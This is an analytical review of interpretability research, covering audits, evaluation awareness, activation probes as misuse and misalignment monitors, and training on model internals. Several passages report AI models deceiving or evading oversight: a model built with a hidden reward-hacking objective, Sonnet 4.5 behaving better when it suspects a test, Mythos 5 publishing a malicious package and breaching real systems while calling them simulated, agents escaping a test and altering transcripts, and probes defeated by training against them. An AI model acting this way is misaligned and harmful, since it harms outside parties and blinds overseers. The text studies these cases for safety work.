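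"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space" (2022) showed that a language model's feed-forward layers revise its guess at the next word through many updates, which often promote recognizable concepts. Strengthening ten of these updates in GPT-2 cut the toxicity of its text by almost half. The largest updates also helped to predict when the guess had settled, and stopping the computation at that point saved 20% of it on average.

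*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduced CALM, the better-known early-exit system. After each layer, CALM computes a confidence score and stops if the score passes a threshold. The team set the threshold on sample texts, with a statistical procedure that keeps the average loss of quality within a chosen limit with 95% probability. They tested CALM on summarising, translating and answering questions with an eight-layer model. An ideal rule that stopped as soon as the top guess matched the final one would have needed only about 1.5 layers per token for summaries. CALM's practical rules made the model up to about three times as fast.

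CALM probably did not need interpretability. Schuster and colleagues cite Geva's saturation events as part of their motivation, but not the logit lens. Other engineers had been using early exit for years, and the closest forerunner of CALM was a translation system from 2020. The team compared three confidence scores, and the one based on saturation in the activations was the slowest on two of the three tasks. In the most lenient setting, it sped up summarization 1.6 times, while a simpler score, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely words, sped it up 3.5 times.

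Like the logit lens, that simpler score relies on a prediction read from a middle layer, but Schuster and colleagues trained the model to make usable predictions at every layer. Without such training, reading predictions from middle layers can fail, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found for the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

Later work offers a more direct example. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski and Schlank, 2024) found that transformers settle their first choice of token, then their second, then their third, and so on. This order appeared in language, image and speech models, and even in untrained transformers. The researchers then designed an early-exit rule to exploit the pattern, and it balanced speed and quality better than existing methods.

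### Attention sinks

Another finding led to a fix that required no retraining. The weights an attention head gives to earlier tokens must add up to one, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when none of those tokens are relevant. Many heads put it on the first few tokens of the text, regardless of their content. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described the effect in 2023 while trying to run language models on endless streams of text. A model can save memory by dropping its oldest tokens, but the quality of its output collapsed once the first few were dropped. Keeping those few along with the most recent ones, a fix that follows almost directly from the finding, solved the problem. The model still can't recall the text it has dropped.

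In 2025 the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba published a change to the attention mechanism called gated attention. It multiplies each head's output by learned values between 0 and 1, which depend on the current token. The gate can reduce a head's output when it isn't useful, so the model has less need for attention sinks. Gating improved the models' performance and largely removed the sinks, and the team built it into its Qwen3-Next models. But the team found the best gate by training and comparing many variants, and the study of sinks mainly helped explain why it worked.

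### The challenge to name one major advance

In an online argument over whether anyone can separate safety research from capability research, one participant said that transparency research had produced almost no gains in general capability, and asked for a single substantial advance in the state of the art that it had decisively influenced. Another offered Hyena, provided that it performed as well as its paper claimed.

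Hyena has not displaced the transformer. Almost three years after it appeared, Muşat and colleagues still described transformers as the dominant architecture for language. Zeiler and Fergus come closer to meeting the challenge because they set a record, but it was short-lived and came partly from other changes. If "decisive" means that the advance would not have happened without the finding, none of these cases clearly qualifies. However, plenty of ordinary engineering research would also fail that standard, and a finding can speed up progress without meeting it, for example by saving a team six months of trial and error.

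In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) write that interpretability research historically had little effect on capabilities, but they list three recent exceptions: scaling laws, architectures inspired by induction heads, and efficiency gains inspired by the logit lens.

Only the second of these is well supported. Scaling laws are formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, training data and computing power grow. Researchers obtain them by training many models and measuring their errors, without examining the models' internals. Scaling laws have been very important for capabilities, but they count as interpretability only if the term covers all research on neural networks. CALM, the example given for the logit lens, does not cite it and performed better with a score that was not based on research on saturation. Bereska and Gavves also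 cite CALM among the architectures inspired by induction heads, although its method, early exit, is unrelated to them.

### Influence on language research

Individual cases can overstate or understate the influence of interpretability research, because researchers remember the successes and may not mention the findings that quietly shaped their thinking. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) looks for this influence across all of natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language software. It covers every paper from the field's two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, 185,384 in all. It also includes a survey of 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

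A random 2023 paper on interpretability and analysis had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation. Most citations of interpretability and analysis papers came from outside the subfield. In a survey, 133 people considered the work important, and half of all respondents said one reason was that it improves models' capabilities. Most thought that progress between 2019 and 2024 would have been slower without it, but still possible. Interpretability researchers rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. They may know its weaknesses better, or the outsiders may have read only its best papers.

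The survey also asked how much the work mattered to particular kinds of research. Of the respondents, 72% called it very important for bias and 63% for reasoning. But 31% said it was not important for engineering large language models, the highest share for any area in the survey. This supports the sceptics, because engineering large language models is the closest of these areas to general capability research.

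Mosbach and colleagues examined this influence by reading the titles and abstracts of 456 papers outside the subfield that drew heavily on interpretability's ten most cited works. Over a third proposed new methods, which is evidence against the claim that interpretability never leads to improvements. But among the 50 most cited papers outside the subfield, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the most influential research acknowledges findings about how models work but is probably not driven by them.

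These figures cover more than the study of internals, because Mosbach and colleagues counted any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work. One of their examples of influence is a group of bias-reduction methods built on collections of stereotyped sentences, which test a model's output without examining its activations. The study may also miss some influence, because it started from two conferences and left out the large machine-learning conferences and the blogs where much mechanistic work appears. Doctoral students made up 41% of the survey's respondents, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research, so the survey provides little evidence about what engineers at AI companies find useful.

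### Potts's reply to the sceptics

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the linguist and computer scientist Potts (2025) says he thinks it is unfair to claim that interpretability research has not led to improvements. He cites work by Zeiler and Fergus, as well as the H3 architecture and a later one called BASED, both of which he traces to induction heads. He also cites register tokens, which are blank tokens that give an image model somewhere to store information, and better steering of language models, and says the full list would be very long.

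Potts also argues, more broadly, that every major innovation comes from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and he counts informal analysis as interpretability. One of his examples is work on attention sinks. Another is how transformers keep track of word order. Early models gave each position in a text its own code, which worked poorly for long texts. Researchers studied the problem and devised codes that helped make today's very long prompts possible.

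Potts uses this example against the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat designs that build in human knowledge. He thinks interpretability can also find simple methods that work at larger scale, and the history of position codes supports him on that point. But if interpretability includes any careful study of a model's behaviour, almost every improvement in AI counts as a success for the field, and such successes are little evidence for the value of looking inside models.

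Potts is much less confident about safety. In August 2025 he wrote that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer, and that the gains so far seemed to come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and sound software design. His example was the episode of extreme flattery in ChatGPT, which Goodfire had presented as an opportunity for interpretability. As far as the public knew, OpenAI had found and fixed the problem without analysing the model's internals. "I still don't have a success story to point to here", he wrote. He said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave, and would fund interpretability to prepare for when such tests began to fail.

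## How interpretability is used for safety

Potts had no success story to report in August 2025, but Anthropic reported a possible one a month later. Its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, often recognised the safety tests that the company ran before release, so researchers altered the model's activations to see how it would behave if it didn't. Developers now also use interpretability to monitor models in service and to investigate them after an incident. The evidence that reading a model's internals helps is much stronger for some of these uses than for others.

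### Auditing a model before release

An audit is a search for dangerous tendencies in a trained model. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release the model, retrain it or restrict its use. Auditors can study the model's answers, its training data and its activations on chosen inputs. To test their methods, they need a model with a flaw that someone else already knows about.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), the exercise that Amodei described. Many language models are trained with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The team trained a language model on invented documents that described 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws it had never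 been rewarded for exploiting, so it had apparently learned a general objective of producing whatever reward models score highly.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed. It could only send prompts and read the replies, so it had no access to the model's internals or to the training data, which contained the documents about reward models. The game therefore shows that auditors with full access can find a planted objective, but not how much access to the internals helped.

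*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) offers better evidence on that point. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of ordinary text. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of the activation *a*, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone, producing *â*. Training rewards the pair for making *â* close to *a*, so the description has to carry some information about the activation. But training does not reward the description for being true or readable, and NLA descriptions sometimes contain fabricated claims.

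The team tested NLAs on an automated benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with NLAs did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. Anthropic also used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model apparently took a situation to be a test but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

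### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this problem in Sonnet 4.5. The company ran 100 scenarios designed to tempt the model into harmful behaviour. The model never took the harmful action, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it said that it suspected a test.

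The researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. They derived some simply by comparing the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" with those for "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from these directions.

When steered along some of these directions, the model mentioned tests less often and took harmful actions again, at a rate of up to 8 or 9%. Most settings gave rates between 0 and 5%. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so the harmful actions probably didn't come just from disturbing the model.

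Researchers still disagree about why the model behaved better. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the test. According to Henry, Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The steering experiment can't show which explanation is right, because under either one harmful actions should become more common as the model becomes less aware that it is being tested.

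The comparison with the previous model probably mattered more in Anthropic's decision to release Sonnet 4.5. The previous model was already in use and had a harmful action rate of about 11%, and the steered Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than that even in its worst result. Testers already had a reason to distrust Sonnet 4.5's score of zero because of what the model had said, and steering let them estimate how far off the score might be.

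### Monitoring a model in use

Developers also use probes on a model's activations to detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. If a probe rates a conversation as probably harmful, the system can block the reply or send the conversation for further review.

Probes are attractive mainly because they cost almost nothing. They use activations that the model has to compute anyway. One alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation. This can double the cost of running the service if the second model is about as capable as the first, according to the January 2026 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of new research.

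A probe alone would raise too many false alarms to justify blocking users. Suppose that a service handles a million conversations a day, that 100 of them are attempts at serious misuse, and that a probe catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless conversations. The probe will flag 99 attempts at misuse and 9,999 harmless conversations, so about 99% of its alarms will be false. But if the service sends only the flagged conversations to a capable second model, that model has to read only about 1% of the traffic.

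*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system of this kind that combines probes with separate classifiers. A first stage that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the next stage. The system used about one-fortieth of the computation of the company's baseline, which ran a large classifier on every exchange, and it refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get around it, and Anthropic reported strong protection against universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on many harmful requests. The two-stage design and the probes both reduced computation, so reading activations accounts for only part of the 40-fold reduction.

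In the same month, Google DeepMind published *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), on probes that detect cyberattacks. Existing designs worked poorly on long texts when trained on short ones, so the team developed designs that handle long texts better. This team, too, got the best accuracy for the money by pairing a probe with a language model, and Google has since put such probes into the public versions of Gemini.

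OpenAI uses activation probes as the first layer of internal monitoring for its own agents, according to the company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The later layers are a model that reviews what the agent did, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. Human staff respond to the findings. According to *Rogue AI Agents*, a LessWrong post, the probes check the model's activations at every token it generates.

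Probes can be made to miss harmful cases. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers reduced the share a probe caught to zero. The attackers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training, which an ordinary user does not have. A developer has both, and can make its own probe unreliable by training the model against it.

### Finding the cause of an incident

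In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Each happened during a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside computers installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model's written reasoning described the internet as a simulation.

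In July, Anthropic had accepted this at face value and reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. For the second investigation, it used several methods, including two that read activations, the NLA and the T-lens. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes just before a given word. A high score for "perhaps", for example, suggests doubt.

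| Method | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Reading its written reasoning | It clearly labelled new evidence as real at only 1% of its actions |
| Showing the same evidence, piece by piece, to other copies of the model | They judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system |
| Replaying the decision to upload the package, with added signs that the target was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45% |
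| Asking whether it was doing real harm | It admitted possible harm in 13% of answers, or 27% when told the answer was private |
| T-lens | Words of doubt scored high at 11.6% of positions where it called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in a control |
| NLA | The descriptions contained a "this is real" signal at 44 of the 234 actions where it called the environment simulated |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that would have stopped it from finishing the task. Anthropic also concluded that it had been reckless, because strong hints that the target was real hardly changed its actions. The first four methods support both conclusions without examining the model's internals.

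The two tools that read activations added weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express. The T-lens difference is only 3.4 percentage points, and the NLA figure is larger but harder to interpret. For instance, when the model reached a real payment page, the NLA described a real page. The activation might encode a doubt about the simulation or just what the model had read on the page.

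NLAs also described some of the model's answers to follow-up questions as rationalisations. This signal was stable in 103 of 2,430 answers, about 4%. Anthropic points out that the model was arguing in those answers that its environment was simulated, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text. The company calls the evidence from activations inconclusive on its own and says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most.

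The investigation led Anthropic to add tests for these behaviours to its checks before release, including a misconfigured exercise that has no permitted solution. It also led Anthropic to renew its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. Anthropic would probably have done all this without the activation results. It never found a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but found that more alignment training reduced the bias.

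Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness after the fact, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. This result strengthens the case for reading a model's internals, but reading activations is not the only remedy, since monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch the case reliably.

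Investigators can't always examine a model's internals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to alter those transcripts, and METR found that they had made small changes to about 7% of the ones it evaluated. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report.

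Henry argues that a sensor inside the model would not depend on what the agents wrote. That holds only if the sensor runs while the agents are writing. If investigators later feed an altered transcript back into the model, they will get the activations for the altered text.

Anthropic has since investigated Mythos 5 again in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which concerns tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended exercise and affected real people and organisations.

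### Why two leading teams changed course

These uses need only a partial understanding of the model. Until recently, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic aimed for a nearly complete one.

DeepMind's team announced its turn to "pragmatic" interpretability in December 2025, in large part because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping they would give a readable account of any activation. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a short list of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what they meant in practice. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but was never likely, and the team could not tell how much error was acceptable.

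The researchers then tried using the autoencoders in practice. They expected a probe built on a few recognisable features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, since it should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. They remained useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

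Other researchers got better results with autoencoders. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes on autoencoder features beat probes on raw activations if they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. It also found that adding a prompt about the task before reading the activations greatly improved the probes on raw activations, especially when training data was limited or the test inputs were unfamiliar. So the comparison depends on how researchers build each probe, and DeepMind's results don't show that autoencoders are useless for monitoring.

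DeepMind's team now starts from a "proxy task", a measurable task that stands in for a safety goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the real goal. Their main example is reducing the effect of evaluation awareness. The team also tries simple methods first. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) again uses the example of Sonnet 4.5, on which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The team doesn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time, but Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version probably dead.

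The announcement drew criticism from opposite directions. Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, replied that the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable. Richard Ngo objected that researchers who must justify each project by its expected impact will miss the deepest discoveries, since Newton could not have predicted the uses of mechanics. Another commenter answered that this kind of curiosity had also driven the progress in AI that now worries people. A team that chooses its problems for their value to safety may understand less in the end, but it is less likely to discover a better architecture by accident.

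The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects on more practical grounds. It argues that interpretability has drawbacks that simpler methods avoid, so teams that judge it only by whether it beats those methods will keep whatever performs best and drop the methods that provide explanations. It also argues that NLAs fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be made up.

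Anthropic's team changed course a year after DeepMind's, for somewhat different reasons. Lindsey attributes the change more to new demand from people who work on safety now than to the disappointments of the older programme. That demand came partly from the attacks on real systems and partly from the declining reliability of written reasoning as a safeguard. OpenAI had also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause. It still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training, but no longer mainly by breaking them down into components.

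### The sceptics' case

The researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published the best-known criticism of the field in 2023, before any of these uses existed. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that whatever someone wants to achieve with interpretability, they could probably achieve better without it. Segerie admits erring toward overly strong claims.

Much of the essay concerns deception. Segerie predicted that if DeepMind announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would most likely have caught the model with ordinary prompts rather than interpretability. Researchers usually use interpretability to explain something they have already discovered by other means. For example, they noticed from models' behaviour that models suddenly learn to copy sequences, and only later linked this to induction heads.

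Segerie also rejects the idea that a model could be made safe by listing all its features and checking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a model that is dangerous or to one that recognises dangers. A model's awareness of its own situation might consist of features for the date, the place and the user's needs, and removing any of them would make the model worse.

Segerie also gives Hubinger's argument that a model may not be thinking about deception during the audit. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may contain no plan to do so, yet still take the chance when it comes.

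The later evidence supports Segerie on discovery. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in plain words that it suspected a test, and Anthropic's investigators could establish from transcripts and replays that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased. Monitoring written reasoning, the simplest tool, might have been enough to warn of the Hugging Face breach. According to Henry, OpenAI said its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running at the time.

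The evidence goes against Segerie on other points, most clearly on cost. Probes do part of the work of a much more expensive language model, and at least three leading developers now use them. In the audit of Opus 4.6, NLAs revealed suspicions that the model had not put into words and that nobody could have found by reading its output alone. Hubinger's argument applies to audits that try to detect deception in advance. It has less force against a monitor that runs while the model acts, because by then the model has encountered an opportunity to deceive.

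Segerie's standard can also be too strict for monitoring, because a new monitor can help without being better than the old one. Suppose a system that reads a model's written reasoning misses 20% of dangerous actions, and a probe misses 50%. If their failures are independent, the two together miss only 10%. If the probe misses everything the first system misses, it adds nothing. Nanda has defended interpretability on these grounds, as one of several layers of defence. The Mythos 5 case shows why a second layer with different weaknesses would be useful, but Anthropic's activation evidence in that case was too weak to show that its current tools can provide one.

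The methods with the best record in safety are among the simplest in the field, and a sceptic might also reply that they hardly count as interpretability. In 2023, Segerie doubted that steering counted, or that it achieved much more than careful prompting. A misuse probe doesn't explain anything about how the model works. The probes also don't meet the strict definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires a claim about cause and effect. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 did at least test such a claim.

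### What a developer would pay for anyway

A developer with no concern for safety would still want misuse probes, because it would have to deal with fraud, spam and stolen accounts and would choose the cheapest filter that worked. The technique is the same whatever the probe detects, so only the choice of target is specific to safety. Such a developer might not look for people seeking help with biological weapons unless it was legally required to or feared a lawsuit.

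Finding the causes of incidents would also have commercial value, since customers are unlikely to want an agent that attacks other people's computers. Anthropic's most useful finding for engineers who build coding assistants may be what it calls a momentum effect. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic learned this by replaying transcripts, without reading activations. The unstated doubts that the activations may have revealed have less commercial value, except to a company that relies on its agents' written reasoning to debug them.

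The value of an audit depends on which flaw it looks for. A model that adds chocolate to every recipe or flatters its users because it expects a higher score is a bad product, so companies have commercial reasons to look for such habits. They have less commercial reason to look for a model that behaves well until it gets an opportunity to do serious harm, because customers will not complain about it beforehand.

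The work on evaluation awareness is the most specific to safety. Steering made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse in testing, so that Anthropic could estimate how much to trust a good safety score. It did not make the model more capable or more pleasant to use, and a company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to question the score.

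## Using a model's internals to train it

Researchers can also use probes and steering during training to influence what a model learns. This might teach models behaviour that is hard to reward in any other way, such as doing the right thing for the right reason. But it might spoil the tools that safety researchers use to check models. Some safety researchers call this approach "the most forbidden technique", after the title of a 2025 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

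### Where internals can enter training

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) lists three main ways to do this.

One is to add a probe's score to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ*p*

Here *p* is the probe's estimate of the probability that the activations contain something unwanted, such as deception, and λ sets how much *p* counts. Because a known formula links *p* to the activations, the training program can calculate, through the probe, how a small change to each weight would change *p*, and it shifts the weights to lower *p*.

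Another way is to use the probe's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well. The training program gets the score but no information about how the probe computed it.

Researchers can also change the activations during training by adding a steering vector or removing the direction that represents an unwanted concept. The training signal then passes through the altered activations, but it does not include a probe score.

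The route matters because training a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable. Nanda worries more when the signal flows through the probe, because training can then use exact information about how to change the score, whether or not the behaviour improves. But he doesn't know how much safer a reward is, and one commenter on his post guessed that rewards would damage more kinds of probe.

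### Features as Rewards

The most detailed example of a probe used as a reward is Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which tried to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and code because a program can easily check the answers. But checking a long biography takes an expert, or a capable model that searches the web for every claim, and training needs many thousands of such checks.

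Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model with about 12 billion weights, answered questions from a collection of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in the answers and checked them with web search. The team used the results as labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds where Gemma makes a factual claim, and the other estimates whether the claim is false.

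When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to decide in a separate prompt whether to keep the claim, retract it or correct it. In one answer, for example, Gemma credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles and then corrected the number to seven. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate whether the response has dealt with the error. The reward for each response is

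reward = *l* × *s* × *p*

where *p* is the estimate from the relevant probe, and *l* and *s* are ratings by the original Gemma of whether the response is readable and on topic. Because the three numbers are multiplied together, a garbled response earns little, however high its probe score.

The team ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's web article about the paper, explains that the trained model could therefore earn a higher reward only by writing different text. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while the team estimates that checks by Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

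The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts.

| Source of the reduction | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims | 10% |
| Corrections inserted into an answer prevent later errors | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the flagged claims | 13% |
| Total | 58% |

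The 58% reduction applies only when the probes check every answer as Gemma writes it and the system makes 32 attempts at each correction, keeping the one the probes score highest. Without the probes, the trained model hallucinated 10% less than the original. With the same probes and inserted corrections but no extra training, Gemma hallucinated about 31% less. So training accounts for no more than about half of the total reduction, and monitoring accounts for the rest.

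Training hardly changed the model's general ability. The largest change on ten standard benchmarks was a fall from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and no other score moved by more than one point. The model still made between 63 and 64 factual claims per answer, so it had not simply become vaguer.

After training, the reward probes chose good corrections and retractions as reliably from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only one training run, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might change the result. Gemini also supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades, so any consistent errors it makes would affect both, although the team checked many of the labels by hand.

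Reducing hallucinations improves both safety and capability. A doctor who asks about a drug gets a more useful answer and is less likely to harm a patient. Hendrycks and Mazeika's distinction between knowing more and being more honest helps separate the two effects. The system caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, corrected 22% of those and retracted 36%. A retraction mainly makes the model more honest about what it doesn't know, while a correction is more of a capability gain because it gives the user a right answer.

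Neither seems to have required Gemma to learn new facts. When the team generated 256 corrections for each error and chose the best, choosing by probe score succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's written ratings. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about the quality of its corrections that its written ratings didn't reflect.

The method could matter more for capabilities than the result, because it offers an easily computed reward for tasks that take a lot of work to check. Prasad and colleagues suggest next using it to reduce flattery and to shorten a model's code and reasoning without loss of performance. Shorter reasoning would cut costs but has no obvious safety benefit.

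### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the technique at Anthropic in 2025. According to Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. From this, an automated procedure produces one set of responses that show the trait and another set that don't, and subtracts the average activations:

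*v* = mean(*a* with the trait) − mean(*a* without the trait)

Researchers can subtract *v* while the finished model runs, which is ordinary steering. They can also add *v* to the activations during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. This is called preventative steering, and it pushes the model towards a trait during training so that the model learns less of it. For example, if the training examples are full of flattery, a model whose activations already lean towards flattery can fit them without much change to its weights. The researchers remove *v* after training, which also removes the push towards flattery.

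Earlier studies recommended preventative steering because it preserved scores on MMLU, but they did not test whether it affected a model's refusal of harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned each model on data that showed either hallucination or sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). Without steering, the models then showed the trait at rates of 89 to 100%. The table gives the rates with the strongest steering, along with the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

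| Model and trait | Trait rate with steering | Harmful requests that succeed without steering | Harmful requests that succeed with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
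| Qwen2.5 14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

Steering against hallucination did far more to restore refusals than to reduce hallucination. Tang and colleagues think that fine-tuning on false answers had weakened the models' refusals, and that steering mostly counteracted this. Steering against sycophancy had small and mixed effects on refusals, and on Llama it made harmful requests somewhat more likely to succeed. MMLU scores varied by only about two points across steering strengths, so a developer who checked only capability would have missed both effects on refusals. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

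### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt, Nanda and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept during training instead of adding it. If *u* is a direction of length one that represents the concept, CAFT replaces the activations *a* with

*a* − (*a* · *u*)*u*

which leaves nothing pointing along *u*. For a concept that takes up several directions, it removes them all. The model has to fit the training examples without the concept, and the researchers stop removing it once training ends.

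CAFT resembles the repair that McGrath says will fail, in which an engineer removes pirate slang from every training update. Nanda says that CAFT still "seems to somewhat work", and that it can work because the model has another way to fit the data. If a task depends on the unwanted concept, training strongly pushes the model to get around the intervention. If the model can do the task equally well without the concept, the intervention only has to make the unwanted solution slightly harder to learn. Goodfire calls the general principle "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that calculates the weight changes).

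*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT and preventative steering in nine experiments with five families of models. Each experiment used data that taught one wanted trait and one unwanted trait. In one, a model was trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The aim was for it to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful in general, as models sometimes do when trained on bad advice about a single subject. Averaged over the nine experiments, preventative steering was among the best existing methods at keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, and CAFT was not. In three experiments with traits that a prompt could not bring out, preventative steering worked in two, while CAFT did only slightly better than one of the weakest methods.

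The results varied a lot between experiments, and the averages are uncertain. Riché and colleagues also tested their own method, which did best overall. It trains extra weights to carry the unwanted trait and discards them at the end.

Both methods aim mainly at safety, since they succeed when a model does not learn an unwanted trait. In one of the nine experiments, that trait was the ability to write in a cipher, so success meant a less capable model. But a method that keeps a model from learning the flaws in its training data also has commercial value, because a company could then use data that it would otherwise have to clean or throw away.

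### Choosing what a model learns from its data

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a later paper from Goodfire, treat steering and probe rewards as versions of one idea. Developers often train a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. The preferences mix many qualities, such as accuracy, politeness and length. If these qualities are independent, the best possible model for such data satisfies

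log π\*(*y*) = log π₀(*y*) + (1/β) Σ log *c*ᵢ(*y*) + constant

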